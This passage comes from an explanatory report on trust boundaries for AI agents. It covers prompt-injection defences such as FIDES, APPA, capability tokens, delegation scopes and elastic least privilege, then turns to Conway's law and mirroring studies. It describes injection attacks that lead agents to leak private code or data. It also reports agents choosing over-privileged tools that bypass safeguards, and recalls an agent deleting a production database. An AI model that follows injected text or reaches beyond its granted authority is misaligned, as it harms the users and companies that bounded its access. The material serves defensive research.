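This works when the agent's next steps do not depend on the contents, but not for a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because the model has to know what the tasks are. In these cases, FIDES can pass the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Hostile text could still make the answer wrong, but it could not insert instructions into the answer. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, similarly uses one model role to control what the agent does and another to handle the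 untrusted data.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt injection attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks. Under the same policy enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. When the researchers switched off the policy checks, FIDES's extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%.

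These models date from 2024. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because frontier models now resist its attacks without any defense, so stopping those attacks is now weak evidence for a defense. The better argument for FIDES is that its refusals do not depend on the model recognizing an attack, so they would still apply if someone found an attack that worked on the model.

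#### Reading in a disposable copy

APPA lets an agent send a temporary copy of itself to read the untrusted material. In one example, a support agent needs facts from a public issue tracker before it updates an internal database. Before the copy opens the page, the agent sets the form of the reply: a ticket number, a severity and a component, the last two each chosen from its own list. The copy reads the page and fills in the form. Software then checks the form, passes it to the original agent and discards the rest of the copy's work. The original agent never sees the page, and its label can stay the same.

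A copy of an agent must start with the original agent's label. Otherwise an agent that had read confidential files could pass their contents to a copy with a clean label, and that copy could send them anywhere.

A correctly completed form can still contain false information. A hostile page might cause the copy to report a critical fault as minor, and even a choice from a short list can carry a little secret information. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore leave the company to decide explicitly whether to trust the reply. Discarding the copy also does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

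#### Declassification

A company can also declassify information, which means letting it go somewhere its label would forbid. The sanitized data in Brewer and Nash's policy is an early example. In APPA, an approved program can remove names or secrets from a document and give the cleaned version a less restrictive label. A manager or an automated rule can instead approve one exact call, such as a particular refund to a particular customer. This approval doesn't change the agent's label or cover the next refund.

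*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) narrows the exceptions further, so that each covers a single field of a single action. Suppose an automated software test fails and its log includes the broken file's name. A coding agent needs that name, but an attacker could have written to the log. Trusted code checks that the name is a permitted file path and releases it only for the file-path field. The log cannot fill in the field that records whether somebody approved the change, nor can it cause the action to run twice.

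In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, no unauthorized field, effect or action got through, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks (about 58%). The check establishes only that an action is authorized, so the agent can still edit the right file without fixing the bug.

#### How much work recovery saves

Kravchenko and colleagues' tests of APPA with three 2026 models provide the clearest evidence on accumulation. On 20 simulated corporate workflows, repeated many times, the models completed 88% to 90% of their tasks and no attack succeeded. With enforcement relaxed, 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded, so the attacks were viable.

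The researchers then removed parts of the system from the agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Without disposable copies, it completed 56.5% of the corporate tasks. Without the suggestions that APPA gives an agent for resolving a refused call, it completed 35%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so blocking was enough to keep the agent safe, but it needed ways to recover to finish most of its work. The developers ran these tests themselves on workflows they designed, so other companies' results may differ.

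Kravchenko and colleagues also compared APPA with two setups based on FIDES. Between 26% and 35% of the attacks on the corporate workflows succeeded against these setups. They caution that this does not show FIDES to be weaker in general. Labels protect only the flows covered by a written policy, and the policies they gave FIDES left out several rules that the workflows tested, such as exactly who may receive a document.

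On a separate public benchmark, APPA again let no attacks through but completed only 64% to 77% of the tasks. It did worst on tasks involving the agent's stored memory, completing 71 of 150 under normal instructions, while one FIDES setup completed all 150. But that FIDES setup did not check what passed from memory to the user, and it let through 103 of 150 memory attacks when the researchers' instructions encouraged the models to follow commands embedded in data.

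### What the labels depend on

Boundaries that follow data sensitivity depend on correct labels. If a company marks a customer list as public, the software will let agents publish it. People and models may also label the same document's sensitivity differently, and many tools return data with no label. APPA marks such unlabelled data as unknown and lets the agent continue until it attempts an action for which the label matters. An approved process must then supply a label, or the system refuses the action. A company can therefore start by labelling the data involved in its most sensitive actions and label the rest gradually.

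Correct labels would still miss some failures. The agent that deleted a production database could have done so after reading only trusted data and without sending any data out. Labels also would not have corrected the booking agent's wrong guess about the departure airport. Ji and colleagues' definition of privilege escalation includes such cases because it covers any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. They acknowledge that this minimum is often not known in advance.

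## The case for boundaries that follow the task

An agent summarizing one invoice does not need permission to pay it or to open any other invoice. Supporters of task boundaries would let the agent read only that invoice, and only until it finishes the summary. A mistake or an attack could then affect very little, whichever department the agent belongs to.

Boundaries that follow the task apply the rule of least privilege to each piece of work. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate. If only one agent could have paid a fraudulent invoice, the company does not have to audit the others.

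### Why companies settled for roles

A bookkeeper may handle dozens of tasks in a day, and no administrator could change the bookkeeper's permissions before each one. Companies instead assign a role with enough permissions for every task that might come up. Supporters of task boundaries see this as a compromise, because the bookkeeper has permission all day to pay suppliers but may need it for only ten minutes.

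Saltzer and Schroeder explained why changing permissions is difficult, though they did not discuss roles. If a file's owner withdraws access while someone is using it, the change may badly disrupt that person's work. If the owner waits until the person finishes, the person can keep reading a file that the owner has just realized is sensitive. Saltzer and Schroeder called such changes "a severe complication" for every kind of protection system.

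Agents remove some of this difficulty. Their tasks usually arrive as text, so software can read a task and choose the permissions before the agent starts. Software can also issue and withdraw the credentials. And since a company can start a new agent for each task, it rarely has to change the permissions of one already working on another task.

In 2026 an international group of researchers, companies and government bodies recommended that developers scope an agent's permissions to its current task rather than to a persistent identity. The permissions should change as the task does, and the agent should need explicit authorization for anything outside that task. The agent still needs an identity so that the company can trace its actions.

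Turning the text of a task into permissions may be the hardest part. "Settle this customer's complaint" does not specify which records the agent may open or how much it may refund. A model that chooses the permissions may misjudge them, and if it reads the complaint first, the customer can influence its choice.

### Credentials for one task

Capabilities, which Hardy favored as a remedy for confused deputies, suit this approach. Saltzer and Schroeder describe them as unforgeable tickets. The main alternative is for the system to keep an access control list for each object, recording who may use it. With capabilities, a company can give an agent a ticket for one invoice without editing any lists.

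In practice the ticket can be a signed token. When the task begins, an issuing service creates a token that specifies the agent, the invoice, the permitted action and an expiry time, say ten minutes later. The invoice system checks the token on every request. If an attacker puts an instruction in the invoice to open the payroll, the agent can't carry it out because it has no token for the payroll. An attacker who steals the token can read only that invoice, and only until the token expires.

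*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the system should decide whether to authorize each tool call when it is made. The user who requested the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. A valid credential therefore does not show that the right principal authorized this action for this task. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that can reliably trace every important action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated, and let them contest it afterwards.

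Expiring tokens bring back the problem of withdrawing access in the middle of a task. An agent that loses access while moving records between two databases may leave both incomplete, so it needs a way to renew its token or stop safely.

The service that issues tokens also needs protection, because an agent that can get any token by asking for it effectively has every permission the service can grant. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar problem with file access. To determine whether a user called O'Hara could get access to a file, one must check O'Hara's current access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change.

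### Agents that choose more power than they need

Strict permissions would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that worked. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three have limited privileges, while the other three have excessive access, make broader or more lasting changes, or bypass safeguards. In one scenario, an agent asked to change an employee's manager can use the personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database.

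The limited tools also return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. The agent can retry, switch to another limited tool or use a powerful one. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the limited ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Errors made agents more likely to choose overly powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce this behavior. After such training, one small model refused far more harmful requests but chose overly powerful tools 60.7% of the time, up from 50.4%.

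Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Some rates differed greatly from the original ones, so the figures for individual models are uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, chose an overly powerful tool in 12.9% of scenarios, compared with 55.9% originally.

The researchers also labeled each tool with its level of privilege. For most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B more often tried all the limited tools first, but the share of scenarios it completed without a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When the researchers also told it to prefer the least privilege, this share reached 51.1%, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

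Newer models may choose tools better, and real tools do not fail on a schedule. But these results are a good reason to withhold powerful tools instead of relying on agents to avoid them. Role-based permissions can also withhold tools, so the results favor task boundaries mainly where one role needs different tools for different tasks. For example, a database administrator's agent may need direct access to the database to repair a damaged table, but not to change who is listed as an employee's manager.

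### Delegation that can only shrink

An agent often divides its task among sub-agents. The original limits hold only if no sub-agent has authority that its parent lacks. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system in which a gateway outside the model enforces this rule by checking every tool call.

In this system, a scope S has four parts: the resources R an agent may use, the actions A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it may not perform. When a parent with scope S₁ delegates to a sub-agent whose role has scope S₂, the gateway calculates the sub-agent's scope as follows:

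S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, and it must obey the prohibitions from both.

Each resource also has a score between 0 and 1 for how much damage its misuse could do. Muruaga's examples include 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for sending external email and 0.88 for a production database. Each agent has a ceiling on the total it may use, and by default the ceiling falls by 30% with each delegation.

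Suppose a support manager asks a coordinating agent to check a refund, the coordinator asks a records agent to look up the customer, and the records agent calls a tool to read the record. If the manager starts with a ceiling of 1.5, the scopes could be:

| | What the role allows | What remains after delegation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Read, write, delete and send; documents, customer records, email and database | The same | 1.5 |
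| Coordinator | Read, write and send; documents, customer records and email | The same | 1.05 |
| Records agent | Read and delete; customer records and database | Read; customer records | 0.735 |

The gateway allows the tool call because the record's score of 0.72 is below the ceiling of 0.735. The records agent's role normally lets it delete records and use the database, but the coordinator has neither permission, so it cannot pass them on to the records agent. If hostile text in the customer record takes over the records agent, it still cannot delete anything or send an email.

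Sub-agents also inherit the amount their parents have already used, so a poorly chosen ceiling can block legitimate work. If the coordinator had first opened the shared document, which uses 0.40, the records agent would have had only 0.335 left, too little to read the customer record.

The company might also prohibit reading confidential data and sending external email in the same session. Once the records agent had read the customer record, the gateway would block the coordinator from emailing the customer. The manager could declare beforehand that the task needs both actions, but this would remove that protection for the session. The company can also prohibit longer sequences, such as an agent reading a record, writing its contents to another file and then sending that file to a colleague who should not have it.

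#### What Muruaga proved

Muruaga proved that a sub-agent's blast radius in this system is never larger than its parent's. This requires the gateway to narrow the scope at each delegation, carry forward the amount already used, and apply the same resource scores throughout. The blast radius can stay the same size, however, because a company could configure the system to pass on everything the parent has.

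The second property is that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. It applies to outcomes that require at least two kinds of action, and the company must have prohibited at least one necessary pair of these kinds for each outcome. The gateway must also check actions one at a time, and the list of prohibitions must not change during the session. Requiring a complete list is demanding. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for the InjecAgent benchmark, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

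#### What it cost in completed tasks

Muruaga also tested the system on AgentDojo. The test software inserted the attacker's call itself after the agent's first legitimate tool call, so the results did not depend on whether the attacks could fool the model. Attacks that sent data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without protection, depending on the domain, and in none with it. The success rate of attacks that manipulated records or settings fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded created calendar events, which the gateway could not distinguish from legitimate work.

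The system is weakest when an attack needs only one permitted action. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks that aimed to cause direct harm still succeeded, because the system does not check whether the details of a permitted action are appropriate.

To measure the effect on legitimate work, Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack. Under the strict setting, which refuses any action that needs human approval, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points. With simulated approvals, it fell by 8.6 points overall, hardly changing for travel tasks but falling by 13 points for tasks in the workplace chat service Slack. A company could probably accept such a drop more easily for payments than for routine summaries.

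The record of past actions covers only one session, so an attacker can have an agent read data in one session and send it in another. Task boundaries could make this attack easier if each task gets its own session. Labels that stay with the data across sessions would help prevent it.

### Who decides where to divide the work

Software engineers have long applied least privilege within a single program by dividing it into compartments with separate permissions. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 211 research works on this practice and 61 production systems.

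Engineers can divide a program by unit of code, for example by isolating a third-party image-processing library in case it has a flaw. They can also divide it by flow of data, as when a web server handles its clients in separate processes that all run the same code. An attacker who takes over one process then cannot read another client's secrets. Similarly, a company could isolate a risky tool, or it could draw a task boundary by giving each customer's case its own agent.

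Lefeuvre and colleagues identify three trust models, which differ in what the boundary protects:

- A sandbox restricts an untrusted component to protect everything else. A company might use one for an agent that reads strangers' CVs.
- A safebox restricts everything else to protect a trusted component, such as the service that issues credentials.
- Mutual distrust restricts both sides. This would suit two agents working for competing clients.

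Mutual distrust comes closest to full least privilege, but it usually slows the program more and makes the connections between compartments harder to secure.

Engineers still divide most production systems that use compartments largely by hand, perhaps partly because automated methods capture little of a program's purpose. A fully automated tool can trace which parts of a program use the same data, but it may give untrusted code access to confidential data because the program happens to connect them. Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that greater automation saves developers work but weakens security. All the automated methods they classified divide programs by code. Dividing by flow of data, which is closer to a task boundary, still needs much more human guidance.

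Automated tools also make two opposite errors when setting permissions. Tools that analyze code without running it tend to grant too many, while tools that monitor a running program grant only the permissions it uses during those runs, so the program may fail when it encounters something unusual. Similarly, a company that sets an agent's permissions from its past work could block an unusual but legitimate refund, but if it allows every tool the agent might need, it grants too much. Language models may help because they can read a task's purpose, but a person should probably still review the permissions for consequential work.

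### When the task's needs are not known in advance

The main objection to task boundaries is that an agent learns what open-ended work requires only as it does the work. An agent investigating a fall in sales may discover halfway through that it needs delivery records. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent connected to GitHub, a service that hosts software projects. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. Its next task is to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the task after that may involve another repository.

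A user can avoid repeated requests by giving the agent a broad token. One common type of token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. The agent could then follow a malicious instruction in a public issue and publish the user's private code. Asking for approval at each step may not help much, because users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests.

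Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" instead. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Some combinations are always forbidden. In their example, these follow the Rule of Two, so no session may have all three properties the rule covers.

Borrowing a permission uses up a budget that refills over time. Permission to read has a weight of 1 and permission to write has a weight of 3. The amount used per minute is the total weight multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination of three properties already present in the session. The multiplier is 1.5 when one property is present and 3 when two are, and the system refuses the third. Repeated requests increase the amount used per minute further.

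In their example of the failing build, permission to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute, and permission to both read and write uses 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then requests permission to write, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute. It fixes the fault in another six minutes and gives up both permissions, having used 93 units in total. If it had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240.

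The illustration also includes an attack in which hostile text makes the agent request one private repository after another. The agent gains access to eight before the budget runs out. The system refuses its attempts to publish anything, even after its access to the private code has expired, because the code may still be in its context. The same rule would block a legitimate request to move private code to a public repository, so the owner would have to approve an exception.

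These figures come from a simulation that illustrates the proposal, and nobody has yet tested how well the proposal works with real agents. It also depends on every route to a resource passing through the issuing service. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits how long an agent holds access, not how much harm it does in that time. An agent can disclose a private file in seconds, so they recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

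The owner still has to set the outer limit before the work begins. For a narrow task such as fixing a build, this limit can be much tighter than a department's permissions. For an investigation that might lead anywhere in the company's sales data, the limit may have to be almost as wide as those permissions. In that case, task boundaries would shorten how long the agent holds each permission but do little to reduce what it could eventually reach.

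## Does Conway's law support organizational boundaries?

If a task needs limits almost as wide as a department's, supporters of organizational boundaries can argue that the company might as well use the department's, because Conway's law predicts that its software is already divided along department lines. Few connections would then cross the boundary between, for example, the finance agents and the sales agents, and the company could check each one with little effort.

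The argument from Conway's law makes three claims: systems resemble the organizations that build them, the resemblance improves the work, and it keeps failures from spreading. The evidence for the first claim is good, and the evidence for the second is mixed. A trust boundary is meant to contain failures, and neither body of evidence shows that failures stay inside a department.

### Conway's argument

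Melvin Conway, a computer programmer, published *How Do Committees Invent?* in the magazine *Datamation* in April 1968, and Softpanorama's *Conway law* reprints it. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because he had not proved his thesis. Fred Brooks later cited it in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, and called the idea Conway's law.

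Conway argued that an organization's designs copy its communication structure. He treated the organization and the system it designs as two networks. Suppose a company's billing program gets addresses from its customer database. If different groups designed the two, they must have agreed on how the addresses would be passed. A connection between two programs is therefore evidence that their designers communicated. If two programs have no connection, their designers had nothing to negotiate. Replacing each program with the group that designed it gives a network of groups with the same connections. A group that designed several programs appears only once, so this second network may be a simplified version of the first.

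Conway put the word "proof" in quotation marks and conceded in a note that the result might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. His more substantial argument is that many designs could do the same job, and the organization influences which one is chosen. Before a manager can assign any work, somebody needs a rough idea of the system's parts. Each assignment then narrows what a group will consider, and groups that cannot communicate cannot easily design parts that depend closely on each other.

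The article's examples are anecdotes. In one, a research contractor assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Conway's law concerns who communicates with whom, which may differ from who reports to whom. Conway expected the two to match only to the extent that an organization restricts communication to its chain of command. If a company's billing staff talk to customer support far more than to the rest of finance, the law predicts close connections between the billing and support software.

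Conway also advised managers to organize a design effort around the need for communication. The first design is almost never the best, so that need changes and the organization has to stay flexible. This advice supports boundaries around the current work more than boundaries around fixed departments.

### How often systems mirror organizations

Researchers now study Conway's law as part of the mirroring hypothesis, which predicts that an organization's ties will match the technical dependencies in its work. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, count regular communication, a shared workplace and a common employer as ties. One part of a system depends on another if a change to the second may require a change to the first. In their example, Bob's task depends on Alice's and Carol's is independent of both, so the hypothesis predicts a tie between Alice and Bob but none with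 Carol.

The hypothesis does not specify whether the organization or the design comes first. Conway thought that communication within the organization shaped the design, but a company may also reorganize its staff to suit the technology.

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies, of which 68 tested whether the match exists. Support varied with the type of organization:

| Setting | Studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
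|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Within one company | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Three quarters of the studies within companies found mirroring, so a company can reasonably expect its software to have some divisions that match its teams. But these studies looked for correlations, and even a strong correlation can leave many connections between teams. The sample also leans toward software and manufacturing. It includes only two studies of banking and one of healthcare, two industries where separating data matters a great deal.

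Open collaborative projects, most of them open-source software, usually did not fit the hypothesis. In some, strangers formed groups to work closely on a problem for a short time and then dispersed. In others, a few core developers worked on many parts of the code. Contributors could also coordinate without talking, by looking at the current code, changing it, and restoring an earlier version if the change did damage. Colfer and Baldwin attribute these exceptions to digital tools that make communication easy and let everyone see the work.

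### How far a design change can spread

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) compares pairs of software products that do the same job but come from very different organizations. In each pair, one product came from an open-source community, whose contributors mostly work for different employers in different places, and the other came from a company or a small, close-knit team. If products mirror organizations, the parts of the open-source product should depend less on one another.

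To measure this, the researchers traced function calls between source files. Suppose a program has six files, A to F. A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. Someone who changes F may also have to change E, which calls it directly, and then C and A, which depend on it indirectly. A change to A affects no other file, because nothing calls A.

The calls go into a matrix M, which has a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if file *i* calls file *j*. Multiplying M by itself finds the indirect routes. A second matrix, V, has a 1 wherever a route of any length exists, and it counts each file as connected to itself. For a program with N files, the measure is the share of entries in V that are 1:

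propagation cost = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ

In the six-file program, 15 of the 36 entries in V are ones, so the propagation cost is about 42%. On average, a change to a randomly chosen file could affect 42% of the program.

MacCormack and colleagues examined five types of software. They compared Linux with two other operating systems because Solaris, the more natural match, was much larger.

| Type of software | Open-source community | Company or small team |
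|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 7.74% | 47.14% |
| Word processing | 8.25% | 41.77% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.62% | 54.31% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.18% | 22.59% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.21% | 24.83% |
| Database | 11.30% | 43.23% |

The open-source product had the lower propagation cost in every pair. MacCormack and colleagues describe differences of up to a factor of eight, but that is roughly the ratio between the highest and lowest figures in the whole table. The largest difference within a pair is about a factor of six.

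Gnumeric, an open-source spreadsheet, had an unusually high propagation cost for an open-source program. According to its records, one person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%. Its developers were closer to a small team than to a large community, which fits the hypothesis. The tangled code may also have kept the team small by putting off new contributors.

The main result also has other possible explanations. Open-source leaders may divide a program so that volunteers can understand one part without learning the rest. Volunteers may also ignore tangled projects, so that only well-divided ones grow large enough to study. And the researchers matched the products by type and size without testing whether they had the same functions.

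This study is weaker support than it first appears for a company deciding where to separate its agents, because it compares whole organizations and does not test whether the divisions inside a company's software follow its departments. The close-knit organizations, which most resemble a single company, produced the more tangled software. Colfer and Baldwin explain that colleagues who can easily talk and cooperate tend to add connections between the planned parts, which often merge into one large system. Managers may not notice this, since MacCormack and colleagues report that the commercial managers they work with almost always believe their designs are highly modular, although the source code rarely matches their whiteboard diagrams.

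### Does mirroring improve the work?

The other 74 studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review evaluated performance, 64 of them in companies. Mirrored organizations did well in 21 cases and unmirrored ones did badly in 10, as the hypothesis predicts. But unmirrored organizations did well in 13 cases, and mirrored ones did badly in six.

Many of the failures came from dividing work before anyone understood how its parts depended on each other. Chrysler, for example, gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers and expected it to work independently. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. The second attempt succeeded after their engineers began meeting in person and talking by phone every day.

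A close match can also trap a company in its current design. Established makers of photolithography equipment, which is used to make computer chips, had organized themselves around their existing products and struggled to see the advantages of connecting similar components in a new way. In another case, relying on ties from an earlier design contributed to flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft.

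Companies did well in all 20 cases of partial mirroring, in which they divided the tasks but kept broader knowledge of how the parts fit together. Colfer and Baldwin suspect that this is partly because researchers prefer to study successful companies. In a theoretical model by Querbes and Frenken, an imperfect match between organization and product also works better than an exact one when the product is complex.

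The closest equivalent for agents would be broad read access and narrow write access. A billing agent could see how the support department uses customer records but change only the bills. This might help it notice an undocumented dependency. It would also give the agent more data to disclose if a prompt injection attack succeeded, so an arrangement that helps people design products may protect data poorly.

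### Organizational structure and software failures

Two studies connect organizations with failures more directly. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili examined 3,404 components of Microsoft's Windows Vista to see whether facts about the people who edited a component could predict its failures in the six months after release. The components contained more than 50 million lines of code.

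They used eight measures, including how many engineers had edited the component, how many of them had since left the company, and how many departments had each made more than 10% of the edits. Another was the level of management at which one person's staff had made at least three quarters of the edits. A component had a clear owner low in the hierarchy if most of its edits came from one small team, but not if several divisions had edited it.

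The researchers combined the measures in a statistical model and compared it with five models based on more traditional information:

| Basis of the prediction | Share of flagged components that were failure-prone | Share of failure-prone components that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
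| Dependencies between components | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational model did best on both counts, but this does not show that the organization caused the failures. A difficult component might both fail often and attract engineers from many departments. One of the eight organizational measures is the number of edits, which also appears in the model based on changes to the code. All the data came from one very large product.

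The study by Nagappan and colleagues gives some support to clear ownership, and perhaps to limiting how many departments' agents may edit the same component. It does not test mirroring, because they did not compare the structure of Windows with the structure of Microsoft. They also recorded which components failed, but not whether those failures spread to others, so a component with a single owner could fail rarely and still bring down half the system when it did.

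Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013), looked more closely at whether people coordinated where their work required it. They studied a data-storage company with 114 developers and an automotive supplier with 380. They first recorded which files each developer had changed (a matrix TA) and which files tended to change together (TD). They then calculated which pairs of developers needed to coordinate:

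CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ

A pair of developers has a nonzero entry in CR if one worked on files that tend to change along with the other's. Cataldo and Herbsleb then measured the share of these pairs that had a tie, such as belonging to the same team, and called it congruence. If ten pairs need to coordinate and six of them are on the same team, congruence is 0.6.

Better matches were associated with fewer failures. At the storage company, the estimated probability that a file would have a defect after release was 18.6% lower at the highest observed match (0.421) than at the lowest (0.156). At the automotive company, the range was much wider, from 0.009 to 0.891, but the probability was only 7.6% lower at the highest match. Defects after release were rare there, so the researchers counted defects found in the final stages of testing instead.

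At the storage company, discussions in chat channels and in the change-tracking system were also associated with fewer failures. Conversation between teams could therefore help, as well as putting interdependent people in one team. If the same is true of agents, an isolation boundary that stops two departments' agents from exchanging messages could cause errors wherever their work overlaps.

Both companies assigned each component to a single team, as a supporter of organizational boundaries might recommend, but the teams' work still overlapped a great deal. At the automotive company, 2,340 of 4,170 change requests (56%) involved more than one team.

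### Why a compromise spreads differently

The failures in these studies are mostly design errors, in which someone changes one file without realizing that another depends on it. A compromised agent can do harm by other routes, so a low propagation cost does not imply a small blast radius.

Propagation cost counts only function calls, on the assumption that effects run from a changed file to the files that call it. A compromised agent can cause damage in both directions, by misusing the tools it calls and by returning false or hostile text to any agent that calls it. It can also use a shared password, folder or memory, which need not involve a function call between programs. In the incident that Jarmak recounts, the production database and backups shared a credential, though they might have shared no code.

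Two programs can also depend heavily on each other and still have a strong security boundary between them. If a billing agent calls a payment service hundreds of times a day, a change to the request format could stop all billing. But if the payment service checks the caller's identity and permissions, a compromised billing agent can make only the payments it is allowed to make.

Conway's law can still help a company guess where boundaries would be easy to add. Existing software often has an interface where two departments' systems meet, and the company can check requests there. The company should test the guess by listing the calls, credentials, shared files and messages that cross each departmental line. Cataldo and Herbsleb's method suggests also counting how often a piece of work requires changes on both sides. A departmental boundary will need more exceptions the more often this happens.

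### Dividing by what is likely to change

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed a way to divide software that does not depend on the organization chart. As Colfer and Baldwin describe it, the designer identifies decisions that are likely to change and hides each one in its own module, a part of the program with a limited interface to the rest. Other parts can use the module without relying on that decision, so they should not have to change when it does.

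Suppose a company expects to change the bank that processes its payments. Sales, payroll and purchasing all make payments. If each department wrote its own connection to the bank, the company would have to rewrite all three when it changed banks. Under Parnas's criterion, one payment module contains everything specific to the bank, and the three departments send it requests in a form that stays the same when the bank changes. This boundary cuts across the departments because the choice of bank affects all of them.

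Parnas called this principle information hiding. The module hides the bank's technical requirements so that other programmers do not have to learn them, not to keep them secret. It could do this perfectly and still let any agent in the company pay any amount to anyone, so the company also needs access control to limit who may use the module and for what.

If every payment goes through one module, the company has one place to verify the requester, apply a spending limit and keep a record. With three separate connections, it would have to maintain the same checks in each, and an attacker could look for the weakest. But the module needs authority to pay on behalf of all three departments. It could become a confused deputy if it uses that authority without checking the requester's own, and anyone who took over the module could misuse all of its authority.

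Applying Parnas's criterion also requires someone to predict what will change and understand what depends on it. Chrysler's experience with the windshield wipers shows how this can go wrong. A company may therefore do better to first put its riskiest shared functions, such as payments or changes to customer records, behind a common interface, and to leave less familiar work undivided until it understands the connections.

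### Organization charts for teams of agents

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring by the limits of human attention. Nobody can follow everything in a complex project, so people save effort by talking mainly to those whose work affects theirs. Colfer and Baldwin review only ties between people. Where a machine performs a task, they treat managing the machine as a person's task and look for that person's ties.

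An agent can read a colleague's entire output in seconds and send messages at any hour, so the reasons for dividing people into departments may apply to it only weakly. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that copying human structures makes agents work worse. Some developers divide a software project among product manager, developer and tester agents. When the developer agent finishes, it has to summarize complicated work in ordinary language, and the tester agent has to reconstruct the details from the summary. Wang and colleagues think this discards information needlessly.

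They criticize information hiding on similar grounds. A human programmer who sees only part of a system may remember why a colleague built it that way, but a model that starts with a fresh context has no such memory and has to guess if the rest of the system is hidden too. In one of their examples, an agent finds that one program supplies decimal numbers while another accepts only whole ones. The agent writes a small patch that makes the error disappear, where a person would ask the other team what the numbers mean. Later agents then inherit a conversion that nobody can explain.

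Hiding information does have the drawback that Wang and colleagues describe, but their argument proves less than they suggest. The agent in their illustration might have done better if it could have asked the other team's agent, which requires a message channel rather than access to everything. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's use of its context can deteriorate and that a larger context does not replace lasting memory. They accept that modules help people control dependencies, verify software and hold someone accountable, all of which matter when agents do the work.

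*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested ways of organizing agents across about 25,000 task runs, with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the centralized version, one agent gave the others their roles and they worked in parallel. In the sequential version, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the completed work of those before it, then chose its own role or decided not to take part. Another model scored the results for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

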